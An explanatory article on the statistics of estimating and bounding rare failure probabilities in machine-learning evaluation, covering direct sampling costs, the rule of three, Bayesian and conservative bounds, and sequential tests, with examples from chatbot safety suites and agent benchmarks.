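# Estimating the probability of rare failures in machine-learning evaluation

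## Rare events and why counting them is expensive

Rare-event estimation is the branch of statistics that deals with outcomes too uncommon to appear reliably in a sample of ordinary size. In machine learning the outcome is usually a failure, such as an image classifier mislabeling a picture or a chatbot giving instructions that its developer trained it to refuse. The obvious way to estimate how often a failure happens is to run the system many times and count. This works well for a failure that happens once in twenty runs, but one that happens once in a million takes millions of runs to measure reliably, and most methods in the field are designed to need fewer.

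### Trials, hits and graders

A trial is one run of the system under stated conditions, and a hit is a trial in which the failure occurs. The event probability, p, is the chance that a trial drawn from a stated distribution is a hit. A chatbot therefore has a failure probability only for a particular distribution of questions. Homework questions will give a different p from questions about explosives.

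An event is rare when its expected number of occurrences, n × p, is small even at the largest number of trials n that the evaluator can check. A failure with p = 1/1,000 is rare for a team that pays experts to read 200 transcripts but common for a team whose software checks a million runs overnight.

A grader decides which trials are hits. It can be a person, a program or another AI model, and papers also call it a judge, oracle or autorater. Many graders return a score, and a cut-off turns the score into a yes or a no. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a judge model that rates each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and counted scores of 0.75 or higher as harmful. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) write the event as R(x) ≥ γ, where R is any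 scoring function and γ is any fixed cut-off. Raising the cut-off lowers p even though the system hasn't changed. This is because p is the probability that the grader flags a trial, which matches the probability of a real failure only to the extent that the grader is accurate.

### Where the randomness comes from

An image classifier is normally deterministic, meaning it always gives the same picture the same label. Only the choice of picture is random, so p is the share of pictures the classifier gets wrong, weighted by how often each one comes up.

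With a chatbot the output is random too. A language model writes its answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each step it draws the next token from a probability distribution that depends on the question and on everything written so far. The product of those probabilities is the probability of the whole answer. The same question can get a refusal on one occasion and a harmful answer on the next. For a fixed question c, Angell and colleagues define the risk as

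Q(c) = P[h(x; c) = 1],

where x is an answer drawn from the model and h is the grader's verdict, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Nothing about the question is random here.

For agents, which use a model to carry out a task over many steps, the environment is another source of randomness because its responses affect what the agent does next. Two runs of the same task can diverge at the second step because a web page failed to load in one of them. One trial is a whole run, and p is the probability that the failure occurs at any point in the run. Multiplying a typical step's failure rate by the number of steps will generally give the wrong answer, since an early mistake can make a serious failure later much more likely.

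These quantities are easy to confuse, and an evaluation can mix them up without anyone noticing. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to one question in 1,000 every single time and never to the others. Suppose a second chatbot gives a harmful answer to every question, but only once in 1,000 tries. Averaged over questions, both have p = 1/1,000, and a test that puts each question once cannot tell them apart. More answers per question can. If an evaluator draws m questions at random and takes k answers to each, the overall failure rate that comes out has variance

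Var(Q)/m + E[Q(1 − Q)]/(mk),

where Q is the risk of a randomly drawn question. The first term comes from the choice of questions and the second from the choice of answers. For the first chatbot the second term is zero, and repeating questions does nothing for the precision of the average. For the second chatbot the first term is zero, and only the total number of answers matters.

Safety tests have mostly asked many questions and taken one or a few answers to each. Angell and colleagues instead drew 10,000 random answers from each of five small open models to each of 313 harmful questions. The questions came from the StrongREJECT benchmark and were asked without jailbreaks (wording tricks meant to defeat safety training). When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B wrote one answer per question by always taking the most probable token, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. With 10,000 random answers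 per question, 74.0% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but rose to 63.9%, so testing one answer per question missed a difference in safety between the two models. The lowest of the five, Olmo-3-7B, went from 0.3% to 17.9%.

The 74.0% includes every question with at least one hit in 10,000 answers, so it is not a failure rate. The comparison also changes both the number of answers and the way the model picks tokens. If the grader wrongly flagged one in every 10,000 harmless answers, those errors alone would produce a figure of about 63%, though Olmo's 17.9% suggests that it errs less often. Even with these caveats, for many questions Q(c) is small but above zero, and a single answer to one of them will almost never show a failure.

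### The price of counting

Direct sampling means running n independent trials of the unmodified system and dividing the number of hits by n. It also goes by the names naive or brute-force Monte Carlo. Its error is easy to derive. Each trial contributes a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise, which has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The average of n independent trials still has mean p, and its variance is p(1 − p)/n. The relative error is the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true probability:

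√(p(1 − p)/n) ÷ p = √((1 − p)/(np)).

When the failure probability p is small, the relative error of an estimate from n trials is approximately 1/√(np). Since np is the expected number of hits, precision depends almost entirely on how many hits the evaluator collects. A hundred hits give a relative error of 10%, and reducing that to 1% takes ten thousand. When p = 10⁻⁶, collecting a hundred hits takes about 10⁸ trials.

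| Event probability p | Trials for 10% relative error | Chance of at least one hit in 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | about 10⁴ | almost 100% |
| 10⁻⁴ | about 10⁶ | 63% |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 10⁸ | 1% |
| 10⁻⁸ | about 10¹⁰ | 0.01% |

At one second per trial, 10⁸ trials take a single machine a little over three years. A chatbot's developer can spread that work over many machines. If each trial is an agent's hour-long attempt at a task, the same number of trials takes more than 11,000 machine-years, which few developers can afford.

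Evaluators often settle for less precision. Liu and colleagues estimate that measuring a probability near 10⁻⁵ reliably may take about 10⁶ samples. That many samples would yield about ten failures on average, for a relative error of about 32%. This is precise enough for many purposes, such as deciding whether a failure rate is closer to one in a thousand or one in a million.

All of this assumes independent trials. A hundred million answers to the same thousand questions give a good estimate of the failure rate on those questions, but any estimate for other questions still rests on a sample of only a thousand.

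### Small probabilities at deployment scale

A one-in-a-million failure matters when people use a system billions of times a day. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's own records to count an average of 2,627 million messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in the week to 26 June 2025. If the probability of failure per message were p = 10⁻⁶, there would be about 2,600 failures a day, and at p = 10⁻⁹ there would be two or three.

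Traffic has almost certainly grown since. Chatterji and colleagues put ChatGPT at 700 million weekly users in July 2025, and by late September 2026 OpenAI was claiming 1.2 billion, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. If the average user still sends as many messages as in 2025, the daily total is now around 4.5 billion, and the one-in-a-million failure happens about 4,500 times a day. This rough extrapolation may well be low, because OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

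Multiplying p by the traffic is valid only if both refer to the same distribution. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of messages concerned computer programming. A failure that occurs in one programming message in a million, and in no other kind, would occur about 110 times a day on the 2025 figures. The risk Q(c) for one fixed question must be multiplied by the number of people who ask that question, which is usually unknown.

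A related quantity is the chance of at least one failure in n uses. One use passes without failure with probability 1 − p, and n independent uses all do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a million uses and p = 10⁻⁶, the probability of at least one failure, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, is about 63%. The expected number of failures, np, is exactly 1 in the same case, and the two are easy to confuse. Angell and colleagues treat them as equal for these numbers in a footnote, but the approximation 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ np holds only while np is well below 1. The expected count is correct even if failures cluster, for instance because a trick question spreads on social media. The formula for at least one failure assumes independence, so it overstates that probability when failures cluster.

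The same formula can be solved for the p that a given guarantee requires. A year of ChatGPT traffic at the mid-2025 rate is roughly 10¹² messages. To keep the chance of even one failure in that year below 1%, p would have to be about 10⁻¹⁴. Measuring this probability to within 10% by counting would take 10¹⁶ trials, or about ten thousand years of that traffic.

### Estimates and bounds

An estimate is a single best figure for p, while an upper bound is a value that the evaluator claims p lies below, with a stated degree of assurance. The difference is clearest when a test produces no hits. Zero hits in 10,000 trials give an estimate of zero, which is not credible, but a 95% upper bound of about 3 in 10,000. A bound can also take fewer trials. Showing that p is below one in a million takes about three million trials if none produces a hit, while estimating a probability of that size to within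 10% takes a hundred million.

Reports can offer two kinds of assurance, and they do not always make clear which one they mean. An upper confidence bound is a value computed from the data that lies below the true p in at most a fraction α of repeated experiments. With α = 5%, an institute that publishes a hundred such bounds from separate tests should expect no more than about five of them to be too low. This guarantee holds for any value of p, but it applies to the procedure and does not give the probability that p lies below a particular published bound.

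A Bayesian credible bound does give that probability, but it requires a prior, which is a distribution over p chosen before the test. Suppose a model's failure rate is known to be either 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁵, and the model completes 1,000 trials without a failure. The chance of seeing no failures is 37% at the worse rate and 99% at the better one. An evaluator who began at even odds now gives the worse rate a probability of 27%, so the 95% credible bound stays at 10⁻³. An evaluator who initially gave the worse rate a probability of 1% now gives it 0.4%, so the bound from the same data is 10⁻⁵, a hundred times lower. The confidence bound, which uses neither the prior nor the knowledge that only two rates are possible, is about 3 × 10⁻³ for both evaluators.

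Whether that counts against the Bayesian method depends on where the prior comes from. Ignoring a prior based on a long record of similar models wastes information, but a regulator has good reason to want the confidence bound when the prior is based on the developer's opinion of its own product.

### Bias and variance

An estimate's error comes from bias and variance. Bias is the difference between the true value and the estimate's average over many repeats of the experiment. Variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around that average. The expected squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance, and running more trials reduces only the variance. If a grader misses half of all failures, a billion trials will give a very precise estimate of p/2 instead of the true failure probability, p.

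Direct sampling with a perfect grader is unbiased, so its estimates average to the true probability over many experiments. When the event is rare, however, every individual estimate can be far from that probability. With p = 10⁻⁶ and 10,000 trials, about 99 experiments in 100 see no failures and give an estimate of zero. Nearly all the others see one failure and give an estimate of 10⁻⁴, which is 100 times too high.

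This is why papers on faster methods usually treat bias and variance separately. Liu and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased however they group the half-written answers the method works on, so a poor grouping only increases the variance. The proof is useful, but an unbiased estimate can still be too low on most runs if rare, enormous overestimates balance the average. Some methods, including any that extrapolate beyond the data, accept a bias of unknown size in exchange for a large cut in variance.

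### Ways around counting

If a test suite produces no failures, a short calculation gives an exact upper bound on the failure probability p. Evaluators who want to stop testing as soon as they know enough need bounds that remain valid however often they check the results. Engineers who simulate car traffic use importance sampling, in which they make dangerous situations common and then weight each crash back down to its natural frequency. For image classifiers, researchers work towards a mislabelled picture in stages, copy the pictures closest to being mislabelled at each stage, and multiply the stages' probabilities together. In small language models, the rare event can be as simple as one unlikely next token.

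Angell and colleagues estimate the risk of a harmful answer by sampling from an altered, less safe copy of the model. Liu and colleagues sample from the original model and copy the half-written answers that look most likely to turn harmful. Other researchers use Markov chains or exact bounds for the same problem. Evaluators can also forecast the risk of the worst query among a great many by extrapolating from the highest risks in a small test. When an agent almost never completes a dangerous task, evaluators split the task into milestones and measure the chance of passing each one. Developers can predict how often a new model will fail in use by having it write new responses in past conversations.

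## What a test suite with no failures proves

Developers often test a chatbot's safety training with a fixed list of harmful requests, such as the public suites StrongREJECT (313 requests) and AdvBench (520). A grader checks the model's response to each request and sometimes finds no failures. A model that never fails would produce this result, but so would many models with a low failure rate. How high that rate could be depends mainly on the number of requests.

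### The exact bound and the rule of three

Suppose that the n requests are independent draws from the distribution that matters to the evaluator, and that the grader makes no mistakes. The chance that all n pass is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises. The upper confidence bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to α. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = α gives

upper bound = 1 − α^(1/n).

If the true failure probability p is above this bound, the probability of seeing no failures is below α, so the bound is too low in at most a fraction α of repeated experiments.

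The bound can be simplified by writing α^(1/n) as e^(ln α/n) and using the approximation eˣ ≈ 1 + x for small x, which makes it about −ln α/n. For 95% confidence, −ln 0.05 is 2.996, which gives the "rule of three": after n trials without a failure, p is below about 3/n. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The approximation is always slightly too high. With 313 requests it gives 0.958%, compared with an exact bound of 0.953%, and even with 20 trials it gives 15%, compared with 13.9%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

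The evaluator must also fix n in advance, because deciding when to stop based on the results requires a different kind of bound.

### One or two hits

The same reasoning works when some trials fail. The upper bound for k hits is the value of p at which k or fewer hits would have probability α:

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = α,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n trials are hits. A lower bound comes from the matching equation for k or more hits. Together the two bounds form the Clopper-Pearson interval, which statisticians call exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself and no approximation to it.

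For small p, the number of hits approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = np, which makes the equation easy to solve. With one hit, the equation is e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.05, so λ = 4.74 and the bound on p is about 4.7/n. With two hits, it is e^(−λ)(1 + λ + λ²/2) = 0.05, and the bound is about 6.3/n.

| Hits | One-sided 95% bound | Upper end of a two-sided 95% interval | Both bounds for 520 trials |
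|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.7/n | 0.57% and 0.71% |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 5.6/n | 0.91% and 1.07% |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 7.2/n | 1.21% and 1.38% |

The two-sided figures are higher because a two-sided interval can miss the true value at either end, so each end is allowed an error probability of only α/2. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) uses this convention to bound the chance of a harmful answer to a single prompt. When none of n sampled answers is harmful, its bound is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n). This is about 23% higher than the one-sided bound of 3/n, and the difference is due only to the choice of interval.

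An evaluator can use either a two-sided 95% interval or a one-sided 95% upper bound, which is about 3/n when n trials produce no failures, as long as they choose before the test. If they plan a two-sided interval and switch to 3/n after seeing no failures, the range they report can miss the true failure rate in about 6% of experiments instead of 5%.

### How often an unsafe model passes

An evaluator can also use the formula for a clean record to calculate how often a model would pass if its failure rate p were at a given unacceptable level. Kaur calls this the false-certification probability and calculates it for eight public test suites. A model that fails on one request in 1,000 passes StrongREJECT with no failures 73.1% of the time and AdvBench 59.4% of the time. Reducing this probability below 5% takes 2,995 prompts, and the largest of the eight suites has 2,100. But if the model fails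 on one request in 100, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many.

The 73.1% is the chance that an unsafe model passes, which is easy to confuse with the chance that a passing model is unsafe. Suppose one model in ten is unsafe, with p = 1/1,000, and the other nine never fail. Passing StrongREJECT then lowers the chance that a model is unsafe only from 10% to 7.5%.

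Claims of improvement are even harder to support. Kaur considers a developer who says a new model has cut the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.05%. The probability of seeing no failures on 520 prompts is 59% at the old rate and 77% at the new one, so this result multiplies the odds of the old rate against the new one by only 0.77. Reducing those odds tenfold would take about 4,600 prompts with no failures.

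A better attack can provide more evidence than a longer list of prompts. Kaur gives an invented example in which a red-team campaign (a determined attempt by experts to make the model misbehave) succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed campaign then favours safety by 9 to 1. An ordinary suite would need about 4,400 prompts to provide the same evidence at the 0.1% rate. But the evaluator has to know both success rates, which means trying the campaign on models already known to be unsafe or safe. The whole campaign also counts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred messages, because the experts choose each message based on the last answer.

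All these figures apply only to the distribution that the prompts came from. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a scale of textual similarity, prompts within the suites scored about 0.18 with one another but only about 0.06 with the real queries. This gap is expected because the suites were built to imitate attackers, and it doesn't show how closely they match real attacks. But it does mean that 3/n can't be read as a bound on failures per ordinary message.

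If the evaluator knows how often each type of request occurs in use, they can correct the bound for a test set with a different mix. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, by Bishop and Povyakalo, treats this problem for protection systems. A mismatch can greatly weaken the bound. Suppose a model passes 300 test prompts, 290 about weapons and ten about fraud, but the two types are equally common in use. The ten fraud prompts only bound the fraud failure rate at 26%, so the overall bound rises from 1% to 13%.

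### Bayesian bounds at zero hits

Bayesian evaluators often default to a uniform prior, which spreads probability evenly between 0 and 1. After n trials without a failure, the posterior density is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, and the upper credible bound is 1 − α^(1/(n+1)). This equals the confidence bound for n + 1 trials. For 520 prompts, the credible and confidence bounds both round to 0.57%.

The Jeffreys prior, another standard default, has density proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), so it puts more weight near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does. After a large number n of clean trials, the posterior for np is approximately the distribution of half the square of a standard normal variable. The 95th percentile of that distribution is 1.92, so the bound on p is about 1.9/n, or 0.37% for 520 prompts. This is more than a third lower than the bound under the uniform prior.

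The uniform and Jeffreys priors assign very different probabilities to small values of p, although both have a reputation for neutrality. Before any testing, the uniform prior gives p < 0.001 a probability of 0.1%, and the Jeffreys prior gives it 2%. A test with no failures rules out high values of p but does little to distinguish among low ones, so the upper bound still depends on the prior's shape there. A prior density proportional to p^(−0.9) would lower the bound to 0.6/n, and as the exponent approaches −1, the bound approaches zero with no change in the data. The prior matters much less once failures are observed. After ten failures, the uniform and Jeffreys bounds are 17.0/n and 16.3/n, a difference of about 4%.

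The interval in most introductory textbooks is r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the observed failure rate and n is the number of prompts. It isn't useful for a suite with no failures, because r is then 0 and the interval runs from 0 to 0 however many prompts the suite has. The formula relies on a normal approximation, in which the number of failures varies symmetrically around its mean. A count with a mean of one or two can't vary that way because it can't fall below zero.

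Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues (2026), in *ANI-Gamut*, avoid the normal approximation for this reason when they test AI agents that configure computer networks. They calculate from the rule of three that showing a damage rate below 1% takes a few hundred runs per condition. Their pilot had between 4 and 20 runs per condition and recorded no damage to other customers' services. With no damage in 4 runs, the upper bound on the damage rate is still 53%. The pilot therefore gives little support to their finding that the type of interface makes no difference to damage, though they also offer a plausible explanation, that the network kept customers' services apart.

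### Ten answers to each of 300 prompts

An evaluator can make n look larger by running each prompt several times. Suppose a model gives ten answers to each of 300 prompts, and none of the 3,000 answers is harmful. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.1% if n is 3,000, but at 1% if n is 300.

Because each prompt is repeated, the 95% upper bound of 0.1% holds only for those 300 prompts, not for the population they came from. Suppose one prompt in 200 in that population always gets a harmful answer and the rest never do, so that p is 0.5%. A random set of 300 prompts has a 22% chance of including none that get harmful answers, and collecting nine extra answers per prompt doesn't change that chance. The bound would therefore be wrong in at least 22% of such tests.

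Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. If each prompt gets k answers and any two answers to the same prompt have correlation ρ, the variance of the overall failure rate is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times what it would be for the same number of independent trials. For ten answers per prompt and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the 3,000 answers are worth about 1,580 independent ones. They are worth 545 at ρ = 0.5 and 300 at ρ = 1.

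A record with no hits contains no information about ρ, because every answer is the same. The evaluator has to take ρ from another experiment or assume the worst by counting each prompt as one trial, which gives a bound of 1%. This bound is always safe if the prompts are independent, since the chance that at least one of ten answers is harmful can't be lower than the chance that the first one is. But prompts often aren't independent. Kaur notes that suite authors write many of them from a few templates, and with 25 prompts per template and ρ = 0.1, the suite's effective size is only 29% of its nominal size.

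The choice of unit more than doubled the bound in a recent study of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and repair software. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) examined SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that runs automatic tests on each proposed repair, or patch. They checked whether cutting off the tests' internet access would make the benchmark reject patches it had previously accepted. They replayed 281 accepted patches and saw no rejections. But the offline setting changed nothing for 222 of them, so only the other 59, all in the programming language Go, could reveal a problem.

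The 59 patches came from 25 tasks. If the patches are independent, zero rejections give a 95% upper bound of 4.95% on the rejection rate per patch. If only the tasks are independent, the calculation uses n = 25 and gives 11.29%. Ding and colleagues point out that the second figure bounds a different quantity, the share of tasks with at least one rejected patch. Two patches for the same task may well need the same missing download, so the task-level figure is safer to rely on.

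Neither bound rules out the 3% rejection rate that the study set out to test. Ruling it out would have taken 99 independent patches. The researchers also excluded thirteen Go patches that they couldn't evaluate, and if all thirteen count as rejections, the patch-level bound rises to 27.17%. They then extended the study to 63 more Go tasks under a stricter rule, which counted a single failed run out of three as a rejection. Two of the 59 eligible tasks had a rejection, but a failed control run made the extension inconclusive.

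Repeated answers to the same prompt are still useful for finding dangerous prompts. Five answers without a failure only bound a prompt's risk of failure at 45%. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports results for two small models on 5,694 prompts. For one model, 4,923 prompts had no failure in five answers, but 790 of those produced a failure in a separate run of 150 answers per prompt. For the other model, 5,610 prompts had no failure in five answers, and 214 of those produced one in the longer run.

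Published results sometimes mix the two units. According to Kaur, Anthropic's report on Claude 2 described 328 prompts with five answers each, and counted four prompts on which the model did worse than a fixed refusal. Four in 328 gives a two-sided 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. Users receive individual answers, but the report did not give the number of bad answers among the 1,640, so readers cannot calculate the failure rate per answer.

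### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software decades before chatbots. Civil airliners are commonly required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours of operation. Starting from this requirement, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* what an engineer could conclude from the best possible test result, t₀ hours without a failure.

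Their model has failures arriving at random at a constant unknown rate λ per hour. The usual way to represent ignorance about such a rate is a prior proportional to 1/λ, but with zero failures its posterior has no finite total and gives no predictions. They used a flat prior instead. The posterior is then t₀e^(−λt₀), and averaging the survival probability e^(−λt) over it gives

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t).

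When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so after any period without failure, there is an even chance that the next period of the same length will also be free of failures. An engineer who wants even odds that a system will run for 10⁹ hours without failure must first test it for 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years, without seeing one. Similarly, under a uniform prior, if a test suite has produced 313 clean answers, the chance that the next 314 will all be clean is exactly one half.

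A stronger prior reduces the testing needed, and Littlewood and Strigini calculated how strong it would have to be. In their example, the software must have even odds of surviving a million hours, and it has run for a thousand hours without failure. Under one of the weakest priors they found sufficient, the engineer believed before the test began that the software had a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours. The thousand hours of testing raised this to 50%.

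They doubted that a good development record could justify such a belief. If a company's last ten systems all met the requirement, a uniform prior on its success rate gives the next one an 11/12 chance of meeting it, assuming the new system resembles the old ones. They concluded that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed. That same year, Butler and Finelli's *The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software* (1993) reached a similar conclusion about statistical testing.

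Cheap computing has since made much longer tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and deny having ever set a fixed numerical limit. But they add that once tests are long enough, the main limit is doubt about the equipment that runs and grades them. If a grader catches only a share s of failures, recording none in n trials gives an upper bound on p of 3/(sn). If the grader always misses one kind of failure, no number of trials can bound the probability of that kind.

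### Conservative Bayesian inference

The main reply to this argument is that engineers usually know something before testing and can use it without inventing a complete prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% sure that p is at most 1 in 10,000". Many priors fit that statement, so the method reports the least favourable conclusion that any of them gives after the test.

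A small case can be worked out by hand. Let θ be the assessor's confidence that p is at most ε, and let the claim be that p is at most some larger value b. In the worst prior, the favourable probability θ sits exactly at ε, where it gets the least credit for a clean record. The remaining 1 − θ sits just above b, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as possible. After n clean trials, the confidence in the claim is at least

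θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

If ε = 1/10,000 and b = 1/1,000, an assessor with θ = 90% needs 830 clean trials to reach 95% confidence, compared with 2,995 for the ordinary confidence bound. An assessor with θ = 50% needs 3,270, more than if she had ignored her prior belief, and one with θ = 95% needs none. The method can therefore save a lot of testing, but only for an assessor who is already close to convinced, which was largely Littlewood and Strigini's point. If both ε and b are a thousand times smaller, the 830 trials become about 830,000.

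Supporters of the method accept that it depends on good prior evidence. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) recommends it for self-driving cars whose design justifies strong expectations of safety, because road tests alone would take an infeasible number of miles.

The method also shows how much a uniform prior can contribute to the conclusion. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) consider the claim that software has about a 99% probability of handling its next 46 tasks without failure. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 trials without failure are enough to support it. The requirement rises to 46,861 when they keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior assigns to failure rates below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above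 10⁻⁴, and leave the rest of its shape open. The worst prior that fits these constraints puts nearly all its probability on a failure rate of about 1 in 4,200. At that rate, software could pass thousands of trials and still have too high a chance of failing in the next 46 tasks. The uniform prior spreads that probability over much higher rates, which a short test rules out.

A single failure raises the two requirements to 9,229 and 52,320 trials. With some partial priors, no number of later successes can make up for one failure. Salako and Muhammad warn that even small departures from independence between trials can change the results considerably, so clustered prompts remain a problem with this method.

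Some assessors assign a positive probability to the software having no faults. Each test passed without failure then raises their confidence in unlimited future use, which they could not get from an upper bound on the failure probability that stays above zero. Littlewood and Strigini, in their 2011 article, favour collecting evidence that software is free of faults. Assigning such a probability may be realistic for a short program that engineers have checked line by line. It is much harder to justify for a chatbot that draws its answers at random because, as Nazeri and colleagues observe, the probability of a harmful answer is rarely exactly zero.

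## Stopping an evaluation while it runs

The rule of three requires an evaluator to choose the number of trials before seeing any results. Few people run language-model evaluations that way. Answers arrive one at a time, each costs money, and the evaluator can count the failures as they occur. She will want to stop early if the model looks safe, and to keep going if one unlucky answer has spoiled the result. Whether the guarantee still holds depends on her stopping rule, which she uses to decide from the data so far whether to run more trials.

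### Checking more than once

Suppose the operator draws requests at random, takes one answer to each, and wants to show with 95% confidence that p is at most 0.001. With no hits, the fixed-size upper bound falls to 0.001 at 2,995 trials. If there has been one hit by then, she continues to about 4,740 trials, where the bound for one hit reaches 0.001. After a second hit she continues to about 6,290, and after a third to about 7,750.

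Suppose that p is slightly above 0.001, so any announcement of success is false. The first check produces a false success 5% of the time, as intended. The second check adds 2.6 percentage points, which is the chance of exactly one hit in the first 2,995 trials (15%) followed by none in the next 1,745 or so (17%). The total is 7.6% after two checks, 9.4% after three and 10.8% after four. Each bound is correct on its own, but she reports the first one that indicates success. If she keeps checking indefinitely, the chance of a false success approaches 100%, because a running average eventually strays from its true value by any fixed number of standard errors.

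This is why Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, reject ordinary confidence intervals for an evaluator who watches the results. An older method is to plan the checks in advance and make each one stricter, so that the total error stays at 5%. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, traces these group-sequential designs to the late 1970s. They suit an evaluation that runs in a few large batches, but not one where the evaluator wants to check after every answer.

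### Wald's test between two rates

Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test in 1945 to choose between two stated rates. Suppose the low failure rate is 0.001, the high rate is 0.01, and the evaluator accepts a 5% chance of choosing the high rate when the low one is true, and the same chance of the reverse error. After every trial, she updates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far at the high rate divided by their probability at the low rate. A failure multiplies the ratio by 0.01/0.001 = 10, and a trial without one multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. The evaluator stops and accepts the high rate if the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, or the low rate if it falls to 1/19.

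These boundaries control the errors because any run of results that ends at the upper boundary is at least 19 times as probable at the high rate as at the low one. Summing over all such runs shows that the chance of wrongly accepting the high rate is at most 1/19 of the chance of rightly accepting it, and so at most about 5%. The same argument with the rates swapped limits the chance of wrongly accepting the low rate at the lower boundary.

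On a logarithmic scale, the test keeps a running sum. Each clean trial lowers the log of the ratio by 0.00905, each hit raises it by 2.303, and the test stops when it reaches either boundary, at ±2.944. With no hits, the operator accepts the low rate after 326 trials (2.944/0.00905, rounded up). Each hit increases the number of clean trials needed to accept the low rate by about 254 (2.303/0.00905). Two hits within the first 185 trials are enough to accept the high rate.

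A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 630 trials and accepts the low rate if no more than two are hits. The sequential test takes an average of 393 trials if p is 0.001 and 188 if p is 0.01, according to Wald's approximation. The true averages are somewhat higher because a hit usually pushes the ratio well past the upper boundary. No other test with the same error rates needs fewer trials on average at either of these values of p.

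Developers of AI agents have adopted the sequential test because each trial is expensive. In an example from *AgentAssay* (2026), a developer wants to know whether an agent's pass rate has dropped from 90% to 80%. A fixed-size test takes about 109 trials. *AgentAssay* reports that the sequential test takes an average of 52 trials if the rate is still 90% and 34 if it has dropped to 80%. The 34 looks too low, since Wald's formula gives about 54 in both cases, but 54 is still only half as many trials as the fixed-size test takes. For harm rates, *agent-risk* (2026) reports that such tests approach the theoretical minimum number of live runs as the permitted error levels fall.

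However, accepting the low rate does not show that p is at most 0.001. The error guarantees apply only at the two stated rates, and a model with p = 0.002 passes this test more than 80% of the time. At p = 0.0039, the evidence from hits and clean trials balances on average, and the model is about equally likely to pass or fail. After 326 clean trials, the upper bound on p is about 0.9%, so the test has done little more than rule out the high rate.

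### Sampling until r hits

An operator estimating p can fix the number of hits instead of the number of trials. She chooses r in advance, runs trials until the r-th hit, and records the number of trials, N, which averages r/p. The obvious estimate, r/N, is too high on average because the last trial is always a hit. For small p, it averages about 11% above the true value when r is 10, and twice the true value when r is 2.

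The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a correction in 1945, which is to use (r − 1)/(N − 1). To see that its average is exactly p, start from the distribution of N:

P(N = n) = C(n − 1, r − 1) pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ.

Multiplying C(n − 1, r − 1) by (r − 1)/(n − 1) gives C(n − 2, r − 2). Each term is then p times the probability that the (r − 1)-th hit falls on trial n − 1, and those probabilities add up to 1.

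The method is attractive because the operator can choose the relative error without knowing p. *Asymptotically Optimum Estimation of a Probability in Inverse Binomial Sampling* (Mendo, 2010) cites a proof that the relative error of Haldane's estimate is below 1/√(r − 2) for every p, and approaches that value as p shrinks. With r = 102, the relative error is therefore just under 10% whether p is one in a thousand or one in a million, but the number of trials needed rises from about 102,000 to about 102 million.

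Rougher estimates need far fewer trials. With r = 10, the estimate falls within a factor of two of a small p about 97% of the time, and the run takes about 10,000 trials when p is 0.001. *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* (2008) derives the highest confidence that any estimator can guarantee, regardless of p, that its estimate falls within a given factor of p. *Probability Estimation with Truncated Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2019) proves that 52 hits are enough to guarantee an estimate within 50% of p with 95% confidence, but an estimate within 10% takes 839 hits.

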